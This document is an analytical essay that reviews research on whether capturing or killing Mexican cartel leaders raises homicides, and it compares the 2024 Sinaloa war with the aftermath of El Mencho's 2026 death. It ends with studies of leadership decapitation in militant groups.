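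The researchers also checked whether homicides rose when troops arrived. In nine large operations covering one or more states, homicides generally did not jump at the start. The exception was Chihuahua, where the authorities captured a kingpin about six weeks into the operation. The pattern was less clear in smaller operations in single municipalities, where killings rose before some deployments and after others. These results make it less likely that troops explain the whole increase in violence, but comparing graphs can't rule out that they contributed.

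The study's weakness is that it covers few captures, so a single case can change the estimate considerably. When the researchers left out one cartel at a time, the immediate local effect was always positive but ranged from about 61 to 175 per cent.

### Where the figure of 11,626 comes from

After El Mencho died in February 2026, Wrate and Saul (2026) reported in *The Kingpin Fallacy* that kingpin captures had led to 11,626 additional homicides between 2007 and 2015. They were writing for the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project (OCCRP), a network of investigative journalists.

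The number comes from Lindo and Padilla-Romo, but the period is wrong because their data end in December 2010. The mistake probably arose because their paper, which came out in May 2015, refers to extra homicides "since 2007". A footnote breaks the total down into about 600 deaths in 2007, 3,000 in 2008, 3,900 in 2009 and 4,100 in 2010.

The researchers estimated these deaths rather than counting them individually. They multiplied each affected municipality's homicide rate before the capture by the estimated percentage increase, then adjusted for population. For example, with an 18 per cent effect, a city in a distant part of the cartel's territory that had 50 homicides a year would contribute nine extra deaths in a year. Small percentage increases across many such places can add up to thousands of deaths.

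The entry for 2007 shows how much the total depends on averages. Only one of the five captures happened that year, when a Gulf Cartel lieutenant was caught at the end of August. The 600 deaths are what the average effect predicts, but the paper's graph shows that homicides in the Gulf Cartel's municipalities did not rise until about half a year after the capture.

The long-run estimates are more open to doubt. The model allows for a general change in cartel areas once the campaign was a year old, but only as a single step. If something else made those areas steadily more violent during 2009 and 2010, part of the increase could appear in the estimates as a delayed effect of the captures. One possible cause is the rise in cocaine prices after Colombia began seizing more of the drug, which made Mexican smuggling routes more valuable. Controls for each state in each year reduce this problem but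 may not eliminate it.

Lindo and Padilla-Romo think the total is more likely to be too low, because errors in the map of cartel territory would tend to hide a real effect. Their reasoning is fair for errors in the map, but it does not cover the other sources of error.

Wrate and Saul also quote a confusing sentence in which the paper attributes 36 per cent of a 130 per cent rise in homicides to the captures, then describes that share as roughly a quarter. The two figures agree only if the 36 means percentage points, since 36 is a little over a quarter of 130. The captures would then account for about a quarter of the increase between 2006 and 2010, and other causes for the rest.

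The same paper appeared in two working paper series before the *Journal of Health Economics* published it in 2018, so it can look like more than one study.

### Arrests, killings and the longer term

*The Impact of Leadership Removal on Mexican Drug Trafficking Organizations*, by Matthew Dickenson, gives a much lower estimate of the death toll. It covers 25 removals and uses monthly counts of drug-related murders in Mexico's 31 states and federal district over 49 months. Murders generally rose after a removal, and the 25 removals were associated with an estimated 415 additional deaths. That is about 17 per removal, and just over one per cent of the 34,000 drug-related murders in the first four years of the campaign.

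Lindo and Padilla-Romo's total is 28 times as large as Dickenson's, although both studies cover roughly the same years. The studies measure different things. Lindo and Padilla-Romo count all homicides and attribute to a first capture everything that followed from it, including the effects of later captures. Dickenson uses data for whole states, where a sharp rise in a few cities can be hard to detect because each total also includes places where the cartel never operated. Even so, the gap is too wide to treat either total as settled.

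Dickenson also found that after a leader was killed or captured, the cartel's home state had more violence than the state where it happened. Killing a leader was associated with more violence than capturing one. The increase was smaller for leaders with a bounty of 30 million pesos, whom the government considered its biggest targets. This suggests that the most wanted leaders are not always the most dangerous to remove.

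Phillips (2015), in *How Does Leadership Decapitation Affect Violence?*, used original data on Mexican criminal organisations and found instead that violence fell at first and rose later, as groups broke up and new ones appeared to supply the market. The early fall occurred only after arrests of mid-level leaders, not after killings. In the conclusion, Phillips is more cautious about the longer term, describing either no change or an increase in violence.

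Calderón and colleagues found that killings rose after the loss of top leaders, while Phillips found no early fall. After the loss of lieutenants, Calderón and colleagues found no clear local change, while Phillips found a temporary improvement. The two studies disagree about mid-level arrests, but both give a government more reason to expect trouble from removing a top leader than from removing a lieutenant.

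Dickenson and Phillips both find that killing leaders was followed by more violence than arresting them. One possible reason is that an imprisoned leader can still give orders or may return, so rivals have less of a vacancy to fight over. But the killings themselves may not explain the difference, because security forces do not decide at random whom to kill and whom to arrest. A leader who dies in a gun battle may have had more armed men, or have been at war already, and his cartel might have produced more violence even if he had surrendered. Killings were also much rarer than arrests, so there are few cases to compare. The finding is a reason to prefer arrest, which already has strong legal and moral arguments in its favor, but we can't tell from it how many deaths the choice would prevent.

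### Close elections

*Trafficking Networks and the Mexican Drug War* (Dell 2015) best answers the objection that governments crack down where violence is already rising. It compares municipalities where the president's party, the PAN, narrowly won or lost mayoral elections. Mayors in Mexico appoint the municipal police chief, and local police can give federal forces the information they need for a raid. PAN mayors were more likely to ask the PAN federal government for help, so a PAN victory tended to bring a tougher crackdown.

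Dell compared municipalities where the PAN narrowly won with ones where it narrowly lost, because places that vote heavily for one party may differ from other places in many ways, while the winner of a very close election is nearly a matter of luck. The sample was 152 municipalities where the margin was five percentage points or less in 2007 or 2008. The PAN had won 70 of them and lost 82. The two groups looked alike on 25 characteristics, including income, population and distance from the United States, and had similar earlier trends in violence.

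After a PAN mayor took office, a municipality had 27 to 33 more drug-related homicides per 100,000 people a year than it would have had under another party's mayor. Before the campaign, the national homicide rate was under 10 per 100,000 a year. Drug-related violence grew to 5.5 times its earlier level where the PAN narrowly won and doubled where it narrowly lost. The difference lasted throughout the mayor's term.

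Dell's evidence suggests that the crackdowns weakened the traffickers who controlled a place and that rivals then tried to take it over. More than 85 per cent of drug-related violence consisted of traffickers killing one another, and the increase was concentrated in municipalities valuable for smuggling.

Dell's study is about crackdowns in general, though. High-level arrests were about twice as common after narrow PAN victories as after narrow losses, but they were rare in both cases. The victories could also lead to raids, checkpoints and arrests of ordinary cartel members. Calderón and colleagues point out that Dell has no direct measure of what the government did. Her result makes it much harder to believe that enforcement merely followed violence, but it cannot show how much of the increase came from removing leaders.

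Dell also shows how a crackdown can lead to violence far away. She modelled Mexico's roads as a network in which traffickers take the cheapest route to the border. In the model, a PAN victory raises the cost of passing through a municipality, which can shift the predicted route to municipalities that don't border it. When a municipality gained a predicted route, the value of drugs seized there rose by 18 per cent, which suggests that traffickers had moved there. The chance of at least one drug-related homicide there in a given month rose slightly, from 4.8 to 6.2 per cent.

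### New groups and stolen fuel

One argument against the kingpin strategy is that it multiplies criminal groups. Wrate and Saul cite an International Crisis Group analysis in which the number of groups in Mexico grew from 76 to 205 in the decade after 2010. Municipalities with more groups also had higher murder rates. But groups might multiply for other reasons, such as a new way to make money.

A 2025 study of 473 criminal groups tested both explanations. It used reports from an anonymous news blog about the drug war to track where the groups operated between 2009 and 2020. Nine of the groups were major cartels. Most of the rest were local cartel cells, factions that had broken away, or small gangs with no known connection to a cartel.

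To test the effect of money, the study used fuel theft, in which gangs tap pipelines and sell the fuel below the market price. The theft pays better when legal fuel is expensive, and prices rose when the government removed subsidies. The study tested whether the number of groups grew in municipalities with more pipeline as the price rose. To test the effect of removing leaders, it checked whether the number of groups grew in a cartel's territory in the years after the cartel lost a leader.

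Leader removals and fuel theft were both associated with more groups, but removing leaders seems to do more to create groups, while a profitable crime like fuel theft does more to spread them. After a leader's removal, new groups appeared and existing ones also moved in. Most of the new presence came from cells and breakaway factions, as one would expect if large cartels were splitting up. Fuel theft mostly attracted groups that already existed elsewhere.

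The study does not treat the link with decapitation as proof of cause, because the number of major cartels in an area was already rising before the removals. Poiré and Martínez would expect this pattern, in which competition comes first and the government arrives later. The Mexico Violence Resource Project, which reviews research on the subject, also notes that further fragmentation may not increase violence past a certain point.

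### The null result and the remaining doubt

In *Doing More Harm than Good?*, an undergraduate thesis at Emory University, Shepard-Moore (2021) found no statistical proof that removing cartel leaders raised homicides. In a simple comparison, removals were clearly associated with more homicides. After accounting for lasting differences between places and changes common to all of them, the association was still positive but could have been due to chance. Another method, which compared changes in affected places with changes elsewhere, showed a small negative association that could also have been due to chance.

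The thesis is a useful warning that the result depends on the method. But failing to find a clear effect is different from showing that there is none, especially when removals are few and homicides vary a lot from month to month. Shepard-Moore makes a similar point, suggests that a weak positive relationship may be closer to the truth, and concludes that the policy clearly failed to stop the rise in killings.

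Splits within a cartel are a harder problem, because they could lead to both the leader's removal and the violence that follows. Both Calderón and colleagues and Lindo and Padilla-Romo checked that homicides were not already rising before the removals. That check addresses wars already under way, but a quarrel inside a cartel may cause no deaths until someone betrays the leader to the police. The arrest would then come just before a war that would have happened anyway. Comparing successful attempts to catch leaders with failed ones, as Johnston did for insurgents, might help. Calderón and colleagues wanted to do this but had no records of failed attempts.

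### Size, duration and place

Lindo and Padilla-Romo's summary for the Cato Institute notes that they worked independently of Calderón and colleagues and used different methods. The two teams' agreement therefore makes it unlikely that one choice of method produced the result. But both relied on death certificates from the same years of the same war, so their agreement is much weaker evidence of what would happen under another government or in another country.

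The best-supported finding is that homicides rise in the municipality where a top leader is removed. For the first six months, Calderón and colleagues estimate an increase of 36 per cent, with a margin of error from about 7 to 75 per cent. Lindo and Padilla-Romo estimate 80 per cent, with a margin from about 22 to 164 per cent. These ranges overlap, so the two estimates don't contradict each other, and both a moderate increase and a near doubling are plausible. The evidence on lieutenants is too mixed to tell whether local homicides fall, rise or stay the same after one is removed.

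The increase lasts at least about six months and probably longer. Lindo and Padilla-Romo found that it continued beyond a year, but their estimate includes the effects of any later captures from the same cartel. Calderón and colleagues could follow only 8 of their 18 leader removals past the first year. Neither study can show whether the campaign eventually made places safer, and Lindo and Padilla-Romo leave that possibility open.

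The studies agree most closely on where violence spreads, which is more along the cartel's connections and valuable smuggling routes than evenly outwards from the arrest. Violence might rise in a city hundreds of kilometres away in the cartel's territory but not in a bordering municipality where the cartel did not operate. Police who counted killings only around the place of arrest would miss many of the deaths.

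## Why do some groups split and fight after losing a leader, and others not?

On average, homicides rose where Mexican cartels lost their leaders, but individual cartels have reacted very differently. In July 2024, US authorities arrested Ismael Zambada, a founder of the Sinaloa Cartel. Within seven weeks, two factions of the cartel were at war, and they were still fighting in November 2026. In February 2026, Mexican forces killed Nemesio Oseguera Cervantes, known as El Mencho, who led the Jalisco New Generation Cartel. Its gunmen retaliated in about 20 states but stopped within days. Nine months after his death, the cartel had a new leader and no internal war.

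Researchers have suggested several reasons why removing a leader might cause violence. More than one can apply to the same arrest, but they differ in who fights whom and how long the fighting lasts.

### A contest for the vacant place

The simplest reason, which García-Ponce (2026), in *El Mencho’s Death and the Kingpin Strategy Paradox*, lists first, is that several people want the job.

Economists model such struggles as contests in which each contender's expected share of a prize equals their share of all the spending on fighting. The version here is only an illustration, since nobody has measured these quantities for a real cartel. Suppose n equally strong contenders want a prize worth V. If one of them spends g and the others together spend G, that contender can expect to gain

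V × g / (g + G) − g

Contenders keep hiring gunmen until one more dollar of spending brings in exactly one more dollar of expected prize, which happens when V × G / (g + G)² = 1. Equal contenders all spend the same, so G = (n − 1)g. Solving for g gives V(n − 1)/n² each, and multiplying by n gives the total:

total spending = V(n − 1)/n

| Contenders | Total spent on fighting | What each gains after costs |
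|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | V |
| 2 | V/2 | V/4 |
| 3 | 2V/3 | V/9 |
| 4 | 3V/4 | V/16 |

A sole heir wastes nothing on fighting, while two contenders together waste half the value of the prize. Going from one contender to two adds more fighting than going from two to any larger number. If two contenders shared a prize worth V peacefully, each would get V/2, twice what they get by fighting, but in a single contest neither can trust the other to hold back.

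The model fails when contenders are unequal, because a strong favourite may face no challenge. Spending is also a poor measure of deaths, since two well-armed camps may spend heavily on guarding against each other without fighting. And the model assumes that everyone wants the same prize. If four regional commanders each keep their own region, there are four prizes with one contender each, and total spending is zero. Counting the possible successors is not enough to forecast a war.

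### Rivals who see an opening

Other groups may attack a neighbour they think has become weak. *Criminal Group Embeddedness and the Adverse Effects of Arresting a Gang's Leader* (Vargas, 2014) compares two arrests in Little Village, a Chicago neighbourhood.

The 22 Boys were a gang of about 150 people who controlled three blocks. They had no written rules or middle managers, only a charismatic leader whom most residents knew. After the police arrested him in January 2010, many members stayed indoors. Two larger gangs, the Latin Kings and the Satan Disciples, moved in from either side. According to Vargas, the Latin Kings had noticed that nobody was standing on the 22 Boys' corners but did not know about the arrest.

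Three shootings followed in February. A Latin King shot a Satan Disciple, and three days later the victim's cousin fired at a group of Latin Kings and hit two bystanders. Later that month a member of the 22 Boys, who had apparently come in from the suburbs to help, shot another Satan Disciple. A resident told Vargas that the rival gangs then stopped coming. Police had recorded no shootings between the Latin Kings and the Satan Disciples in that territory in the year before the arrest, so the first two shootings were part of a new fight, between gangs that had not lost anyone to the arrest.

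The Latin Kings lost their neighbourhood leader in September 2008, when the FBI targeted him and 17 of his block leaders. The gang held about four square miles, and senior leaders in prison quickly named replacements. A violence-prevention worker recalled that the streets were quiet for a week and then returned to normal. Vargas found no change in violent crime there.

Vargas compares only two gangs, and the rise in violence consisted of three shootings in a very small area. Vargas reports a statistically significant increase of 1.38 violent crimes per 1,000 residents in the first month, but the printed margin of error would put that estimate just short of the usual threshold for significance. The court records and interviews are more convincing than the statistics, but they show only how an arrest can backfire, not how often it does. Burke (2023) studied Chicago's Westside from 2010 to 2019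 and argues in *Reducing organized criminal violence through leadership removals* that arresting the leaders of drug-selling gangs reduced gun violence in open-air drug markets.

### Local cells without supervision

A leader may also have been restraining lower-ranking members. García-Ponce argues that a cartel's chain of command disciplines its local cells, and that cells without oversight may switch from long-distance drug smuggling, which takes a lot of coordination, to extortion and kidnapping, which take much less. Militant groups may lose control of their members in a similar way.

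Here the victims are mostly ordinary residents, and the harm may not appear in homicide figures, since a shopkeeper who pays an extortionist isn't killed. This mechanism could help explain why killings also rose among people outside the age group most involved in the drug trade, as Calderón and colleagues found. It should matter less in a group like the Latin Kings, where new supervisors took over within days.

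### Retaliation against the state

Members of a group may attack the government to punish it or deter further operations, even if they have no dispute among themselves.

On 22 February 2026, the day El Mencho died, gunmen blocked highways, burned vehicles and shops, and ambushed security forces. At least 25 members of the National Guard died. The violence killed more than 70 people in all, according to the Associated Press report *Mexico's most powerful cartels adapt* (Verza, 2026).

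Counts of the affected states range from 19 to 25, depending on which incidents they include. *Decentralised Activation, Not Coordinated Campaign*, from CDDRL, a research centre at Stanford University, merges two sets of incident reports and counts 370 incidents in 25 states. It attributes them to local groups that acted separately, without a coordinated national campaign.

Violent events rose more than tenfold on the day of the killing and returned to their earlier level the next day, according to Vision of Humanity, the website that publishes the annual Mexico Peace Index. It used data from ACLED, an organisation that tracks political violence through news reports and local partners. ACLED leaves property damage and roadblocks out of this count, which may be why other accounts describe several days of disruption.

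A cartel doesn't win smuggling routes by fighting the army, so its members have less reason to keep fighting than they would in a war with a rival. But a short wave of retaliation can still kill dozens of people.

### Bosses who expect a short future

An arrest may also change how bosses who are still free behave. *The Logic of Violence in Drug War* (Castillo and Kronick, 2020) starts from the fact that traffickers cannot take a broken agreement to court. A deal to share smuggling routes therefore lasts only while each boss gains more by keeping it than by breaking it. Most of the gain from keeping it lies in the future, so a boss who expects to be dead or in prison soon has less reason to keep the deal.

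A second illustration shows how this works. Two bosses have a truce that pays each of them 3 a year. Either can betray the other and collect 5 for one year, after which they fight and get 1 a year from then on. Let β, the discount factor, be what a payoff of 1 next year is worth to a boss today. Then

keeping the truce is worth 3 + 3β + 3β² + … = 3/(1 − β)

betraying it is worth 5 + β + β² + … = 5 + β/(1 − β)

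Keeping the truce is at least as good for a boss as betraying it when the discount factor β is 0.5 or more. Castillo and Kronick write this factor as β = δp, where δ is the boss's ordinary patience and p is the chance of still being in charge next period. For a boss with δ = 0.6 who is sure to stay in charge, the truce is worth 7.5 and betrayal 6.5. If a higher risk of arrest or death lowers p to 0.8, β falls to 0.48. The truce is then worth about 5.8 and betrayal about 5.9, so the boss attacks even though the rival has done nothing wrong. With this level of patience, the boss attacks once p falls below 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83.

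In Castillo and Kronick's own model, n cartels divide up smuggling routes in each period through a contest like the earlier one. A cartel that breaks a completely peaceful agreement takes almost the whole trade for one period. If all the cartels then go back to fighting permanently, their condition for peace becomes

β ≥ n/(n + 1)

A truce between two cartels requires a discount factor (a measure of patience) of about 0.67, and a truce among four requires 0.8. Removing a leader could therefore damage a truce in two ways, by making the surviving bosses less patient and by splitting a cartel, which raises the patience a truce requires. Castillo and Kronick study only the loss of patience in detail. They hold the number of cartels fixed, leave out wars of succession, and caution that results about the number of cartels depend more on their assumptions.

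They also examine drug seizures, which can raise traffickers' profits if buyers keep buying as the price goes up. In their model, higher profits do not break a complete peace among patient bosses, but they do increase fighting once peace has collapsed. This fits two findings from Mexico. Castillo and Kronick find that seizures did not drive violence between cartels before 2006. For the later period, Castillo, Mejía and Restrepo estimate that each 1 per cent fall in the cocaine supply raised homicide rates by 0.12 to 0.16 per cent in the municipalities most exposed to trafficking.

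Bosses might also stop caring about the future because they expect the market to decline. Castillo Quintana, in *What reduces drug-trafficking-related violence?*, argues that traffickers may find it harder to share a shrinking market peacefully, for example after a government announces that it will legalise a drug but before the change takes effect.

If impatience matters, violence should increase even between cartels that have lost nobody, and perhaps before any arrest. Castillo and Kronick suggest that merely publishing the Mexican government's list of most-wanted traffickers could have weakened truces. This is hard to test because if every boss in the country became less patient, killings would also rise in some of the places that Lindo and Padilla-Romo used for comparison, and their estimate would miss that part of the effect.

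The truce model fails in several situations. Even when it shows that a truce could last, bosses may not trust one another enough to start one. It also assumes that bosses care only about their own time in charge, but some may be planning to hand over to a son. The threat of arrest can support a truce if it is aimed at whoever breaks it. In Castillo and Kronick's model, targeting only the cartel that breaks an agreement reduces violence, while seizing more drugs from every cartel whenever violence rises can increase it. The truce model also treats each cartel as a single person, so it cannot represent a cartel that splits.

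### When alliances stop fitting together

Splits also change the relations among all the groups in a country. Contreras Velasco (2023), in *Unintended consequences of state action*, recorded whether each of 11 Mexican criminal organisations split in each year from 2004 to 2020. Organisations split in 18 of the 24 cases in which they lost a leader to death or extradition that year, and in none of the 163 cases in which they did not.

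The difference is striking, but yearly records do not show whether the split or the removal came first, and a quarrel inside the cartel could again have caused both. All 18 splits also happened in years when the organisation faced a military operation and was at war with another group, so losing a leader was not the only pressure on it.

Contreras Velasco then looked at every set of three organisations. Sociologists call a set "balanced" if all three are allies, or if two allies share an enemy. A set is unbalanced if, say, one organisation has two allies that are enemies of each other, because it may have to choose between them. Every set was balanced from 2004 to 2010, but only about two-thirds were from 2011 onwards. Assigning alliances and conflicts by coin toss would make about half the sets balanced.

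Contreras Velasco argues that the kingpin strategy upset a stable arrangement and so increased violence. The dates only partly support this, because homicides had already surged by 2010, when the network was still perfectly balanced. Unbalanced alliances cannot explain that first surge, though they may have made later peace harder. The number of violent conflicts among these 11 groups also fell from nine in 2012 to six in 2018, which was Mexico's most violent year up to then. Violence could still rise because a few conflicts can kill more people than many, and much of the later fighting involved smaller groups outside the sample.

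### The war in Sinaloa

The Sinaloa Cartel was a confederation of groups. Two of the most powerful were the Mayiza, loyal to Zambada, and the Chapitos, led by sons of Zambada's former partner Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán, who was in prison in the United States. On 25 July 2024 Zambada landed at a US airport and went straight into custody. Verza reports that the Chapitos had kidnapped him. One of Guzmán's sons surrendered the same day.

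Open fighting began in Culiacán, the capital of Sinaloa, on 9 September. ACLED recorded at least 116 violent events in the state between July and September, double the number in the previous three months, and then 330 between October and December. In 2025 the war spread to neighbouring Durango and to Baja California Sur. Violence also rose by 50 per cent in Sonora and 21 per cent in Baja California, where allies of the two factions fought over routes to the US border.

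Several of the mechanisms seem to have played a part. The factions fought for control of the cartel's territory and trade, as in a contest for a vacancy. The Jalisco cartel, an outsider, also saw an opportunity and clashed with the Sinaloa Cartel over trafficking corridors in Nayarit. Splintering continued too, and by July 2026, Tapia Sandoval (2026), in *Guerra por el Cártel de Sinaloa*, counted four factions and more than 20 cells.

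But the war is weaker evidence against the kingpin strategy than it first appears. By Verza's account, one faction of the cartel handed Zambada over to US authorities, the enemy of both factions. Police did not track him down first and set off a fight among his subordinates. In terms of the truce model, the kidnapping was the betrayal and the war was the response. If the Chapitos were already willing to betray him, the alliance may have been close to collapse whether or not the US was ready to imprison him. The US role is also disputed, with Mexico accusing Washington of interfering and US officials denying it.

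Mexican security forces have since detained hundreds of people from both factions, but the arrests did not end the war. Miguel Calderón, of a citizens' security council in Sinaloa, told Verza that the groups made up for their losses by recruiting ever younger people.

### What analysts expected in Jalisco

Nine days after El Mencho's death, García-Ponce described three possible outcomes. In the first, regional commanders would agree to divide the cartel's territory, and violence would rise briefly and then settle. In the second, which García-Ponce considered most consistent with past research, the cartel would split into factions that fought each other across western and central Mexico. In the third and most hopeful, the government would follow up with a long campaign against the cartel's commanders, finances and political contacts.

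Vision of Humanity, using information up to March, also warned of a succession struggle, but noted reports that the cartel might already have chosen El Mencho's stepson, Juan Carlos Valencia González, as its new leader. If his authority held, the risk of war would fall. El Mencho had also reportedly overseen a new alliance with the Chapitos, which could break down without him.

By late November the cartel had not visibly split. Verza describes the stepson as its leader, and the security analyst David Saucedo told her that the transition had avoided the infighting seen in Sinaloa. This outcome is closest to García-Ponce's first scenario, though the government also arrested more commanders, as in the third. García-Ponce did not give probabilities for any of the scenarios, so the outcome cannot show whether expecting fragmentation was unreasonable or was reasonable but turned out wrong.

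The table compares ACLED's counts of violent events involving criminal groups from January to 28 August 2026 with the same months of 2025. It leaves out clashes with security forces.

| Place | Change in violent events | What else happened |
|---|---|---|
| Jalisco | −41% | El Mencho killed in February; no visible split |
| Sinaloa | −29% | Fighting moved from Culiacán to the south of the state |
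| Michoacán | −15% | Violence fell in some hotspots and rose in avocado-growing areas |
| Morelos | +78% | Arrests of local extortion leaders and public officials |
| Mexico as a whole | −19% | |

The fall in Jalisco is the opposite of what the averages from Calderón's presidency would suggest after the loss of a top leader, but it doesn't show that killing El Mencho reduced violence there. Events had already fallen by 21 per cent between 2024 and 2025, while he was alive, and the 2026 figures include the seven weeks before his death. The cartel also has few rivals to fight in Jalisco because it dominates the state, and it can avoid violence while troops are around. It kept fighting in Michoacán and Baja California.

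These counts also measure how often violence occurs, not how many people die, and they depend on what journalists dare to report. Verza notes that homicides have fallen nationally but disappearances have not. A group that hides its victims' bodies lowers the recorded homicide rate without killing fewer people.

The 29 per cent fall in Sinaloa is measured against a year of open war, so it does not mean peace. Violence fell in Culiacán partly because the Mayiza won fights against the Chapitos there. It fell further in July and August, which local accounts attribute to a federal operation on 8 July that killed the Chapitos' commander in the city, so removing a leader may sometimes help end a local fight. Meanwhile violence doubled in the port of Mazatlán and rose fivefold in Escuinapa, further south.

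Morelos looks more like Vargas's account of the 22 Boys. About 11 criminal groups compete in this small state, many of them through extortion. In 2025 the authorities arrested members of one gang in the town of Yautepec and the leader of another in Cuautla. In the first eight months of 2026, Yautepec had nearly twice as many violent events as in all of 2025, and Cuautla had five times as many. Rivals competing for the weakened gangs' extortion business would explain this, though nobody has tested whether the arrests caused the increase.

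### Why Jalisco did not follow Sinaloa

One proposed explanation is the Jalisco cartel's structure. García-Ponce, following the security analyst Eduardo Guerrero, described it as a network of semi-autonomous regional franchises. Commanders who already ran their own regions might prefer to keep them rather than fight over the whole cartel. But Vision of Humanity considered El Mencho's control unusually centralised, and Saucedo considers the cartel a pyramid.

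The cartel's structure is a poor explanation for what happened if analysts cannot agree whether it was a loose network or a pyramid. Sinaloa also counts against the franchise argument, because it was a confederation whose parts were used to running themselves, and they still went to war. Loose organisation may help prevent fighting when each part is content with its own territory, but it also gives each part its own gunmen.

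A more convincing explanation is that the Jalisco cartel had a successor whom others accepted. Vision of Humanity reported that some officials and analysts thought Valencia González had considerable legitimacy within the cartel. Members of the Latin Kings similarly knew who had the right to appoint the next leader. The explanation also fits the contest model, in which a sole heir has no rival to fight. However, it is weakened by the fact that legitimacy is easiest to recognise afterwards. If a war had broken out, analysts might have said that a stepson was never likely to command respect.

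Continued arrests may have helped too. Analysts had feared a clash between Valencia González and another senior figure, Audias Flores Silva, whom Mexican forces arrested in April. In the contest model, going from two contenders to one reduces spending on fighting from V/2 to zero, so removing a second leader could prevent a war that removing the first had made possible. Saucedo thinks that later arrests of regional leaders also strengthened the new boss indirectly. But the cartel was reported to have chosen Valencia González in March, before Flores Silva's arrest, so a war may not have been coming anyway. In Sinaloa, hundreds of arrests hit both sides and left both able to fight, which shows that arrests alone do not settle a conflict.

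The two leaders also fell in different ways. Soldiers killed El Mencho, which gave his followers a common enemy, while Zambada's followers could blame their own partners for his capture. Earlier studies of Mexico found more violence after killings than after arrests, but the reverse happened in these two cases. Whether a leader was betrayed from inside or attacked from outside might matter more than whether he was imprisoned or killed. None of the earlier statistical studies separated betrayals from outside attacks.

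The Jalisco cartel was also lucky that its main rival, the Sinaloa Cartel, was too busy with its own war to exploit El Mencho's death. Part of the Sinaloa Cartel had reportedly become an ally. A group that loses its leader while its rivals are strong and united may fare much worse.

These two cases are not enough to tell the explanations apart, because Jalisco had an accepted heir, an outside enemy and a distracted rival, while Sinaloa had none of the three.

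### The capture of Fausto Isidro Meza Flores

On 20 November 2026 Mexican forces captured Fausto Isidro Meza Flores, known as El Chapo Isidro, and 15 members of his organisation in Guasave, northern Sinaloa. Violence around the operation killed 11 people, according to Global News' *Violence erupts in northern Mexico after capture of cartel leader, killing 11*.

Meza Flores led his own trafficking group, which sided first with the Chapitos and later with the Mayiza. In October, *Two Years On, the Sinaloa Cartel War Changes Shape* (Dudley, Dittmar and Bonello, 2026) reported that he was gaining ground. *Chapo Isidro’s Capture Shakes Up the Sinaloa Cartel War* (Dittmar, 2026) argues that his arrest threatens the Mayiza's advantage over the Chapitos.

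Vanda Felbab-Brown, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, told Verza that the capture of Meza Flores fits a strategy of targeting the middle ranks of criminal groups, which she considers more effective than going after top bosses alone. But although Meza Flores was in the middle ranks of the Sinaloa Cartel as a whole, he was the boss in northern Sinaloa, and his removal leaves a vacancy there. His lieutenants could fight over it, the Chapitos could try to take his territory, or the Mayiza could absorb his group without much trouble.

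The violence around the capture is a poor guide to whether the group will split and fight. War broke out in Culiacán 46 days after Zambada's arrest in 2024. The same delay after Meza Flores's capture would last until 5 January 2027.

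## When does removing leaders weaken militant groups?

There are far more cases to study among militant groups than among drug cartels, but the studies conflict. Price finds that terrorist groups end sooner after losing a leader, and Johnston finds that governments are more likely to defeat an insurgency after its leader is removed. Jordan, however, concludes that targeting leaders has been largely ineffective and often leads to more terrorism. *The Wane of Command* (Rigterink 2020) finds that militant groups in Pakistan attacked more often after a US drone killed one of their leaders than after a drone missed one.

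| Study | Cases | Main comparison | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 207 terrorist groups, 1970–2008 | Groups that had not lost a leader | End of the group | 3.6 to 6.7 times as likely |
| Johnston | 118 attempts on insurgent leaders | Failed attempts | Government victory that year | 32 percentage points more likely |
| Jordan | 1,276 targeting incidents, 1970–2016 | Different kinds of group | New attacks within a year | Islamist groups 2.9 times as likely as others |
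| Rigterink | 45 drone strikes on leaders, 2004–2015 | Strikes that missed | Number of attacks | 48 to 70 per cent more in three of the next six months |

These results conflict less than they seem to. A group could attack more often for half a year after losing its leader and still disappear five years earlier than it otherwise would have. Together, the studies suggest that removing a leader does the most damage to a young group that depends on one person, and much less to an established group with rules for choosing a successor.

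### How long groups last

Price included groups that had carried out at least four attacks, at least one of them fatal, or that appeared on a major state's list of terrorist organisations. Price counted a group as ended once it had gone two years without a violent attack. By 2008, 71 per cent of the groups that had lost a leader had ended, compared with 58 per cent of the rest.

Those percentages are a poor guide to the effect, because a group that lasts longer has more time to lose a leader. Price therefore used a survival model, which estimates the hazard rate, the likelihood that a group ends in a given year if it has lasted until then. Suppose 5 in every 100 six-year-old groups end in a typical year. If losing a leader multiplies the hazard rate by four, about 20 in every 100 that lost a leader would end.

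The multiplier in Price's main models ranges from 3.6 to 6.7, depending on whether the model lets the effect last for one year, for two years or indefinitely. Another version lets the effect shrink with time:

multiplier = e^(2.17 − 0.073t)

Here t is the age of the group in years. The multiplier is about 8.8 at the start of a group's life, 4.2 after ten years and 2.0 after twenty. Price writes that decapitation may have no effect after about twenty years, although the formula still gives a doubling at that age. The threshold is presumably where the estimate becomes too uncertain to rule out no effect. Jordan (2012), a response to Price and Johnston in *Article Review 15*, describes the same twenty-year threshold as a point of agreement.

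Jordan and Price disagree about how long to wait for results. Jordan's earlier work tested whether a group had collapsed within two years of losing its leader. Price considers that too strict, since only 40 of the 131 groups that lost a leader had ended by then. Jordan replies that if a group ends ten years later, something else may have ended it. This is a good objection to the model in which the effect lasts indefinitely, but it has less force against the one-year model, in which groups that had just lost a leader were still more likely to end.

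Badly run groups may also be more likely both to lose their leaders and to collapse. To check this, Price looked at 11 leaders who died of illness or in accidents, which can happen in well-run groups too. Their groups were 2.5 times as likely to end as groups that had not lost a leader this way. This suggests that leaders matter, although the result narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. The effect is also smaller than the one Price finds for killings and arrests, as expected if some of the groups whose leaders were killed or arrested were already in trouble.

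Groups that forced out their own leader, or whose leader resigned, also ended sooner. Price infers that governments may not need to kill or capture anyone, and could instead encourage a group's internal quarrels. But a failing group is more likely to throw out its leader, so the decline may often have begun before the leader left.

Losing a leader seems to remove religious groups' unusual durability, leaving them roughly as likely to end as nationalist groups that have also lost one. Price's finding that religious groups are almost five times as likely as nationalist groups to end after losing a leader seems to contradict Jordan directly, but the model's design implies that the "five times" is an extra effect on top of a low starting point. Religious groups' hazard of ending was about 77 per cent below that of nationalist groups to begin with, and multiplying 0.23 by 5 gives about 1.1. Of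 the 36 religious groups in the data that lost a leader, 16 had ended by 2008, compared with 23 of the 36 nationalist groups that lost one.

### Groups that can replace a leader

Price argues that terrorist leaders are hard to replace partly because they avoid building an organisation that could run without them. Written procedures would help the police, and a well-trained deputy might take over. Abimael Guzmán, who led the Shining Path insurgency in Peru, reportedly prepared none of his lieutenants to command in his absence. His capture in 1992 is one of the best-known successes of decapitation.

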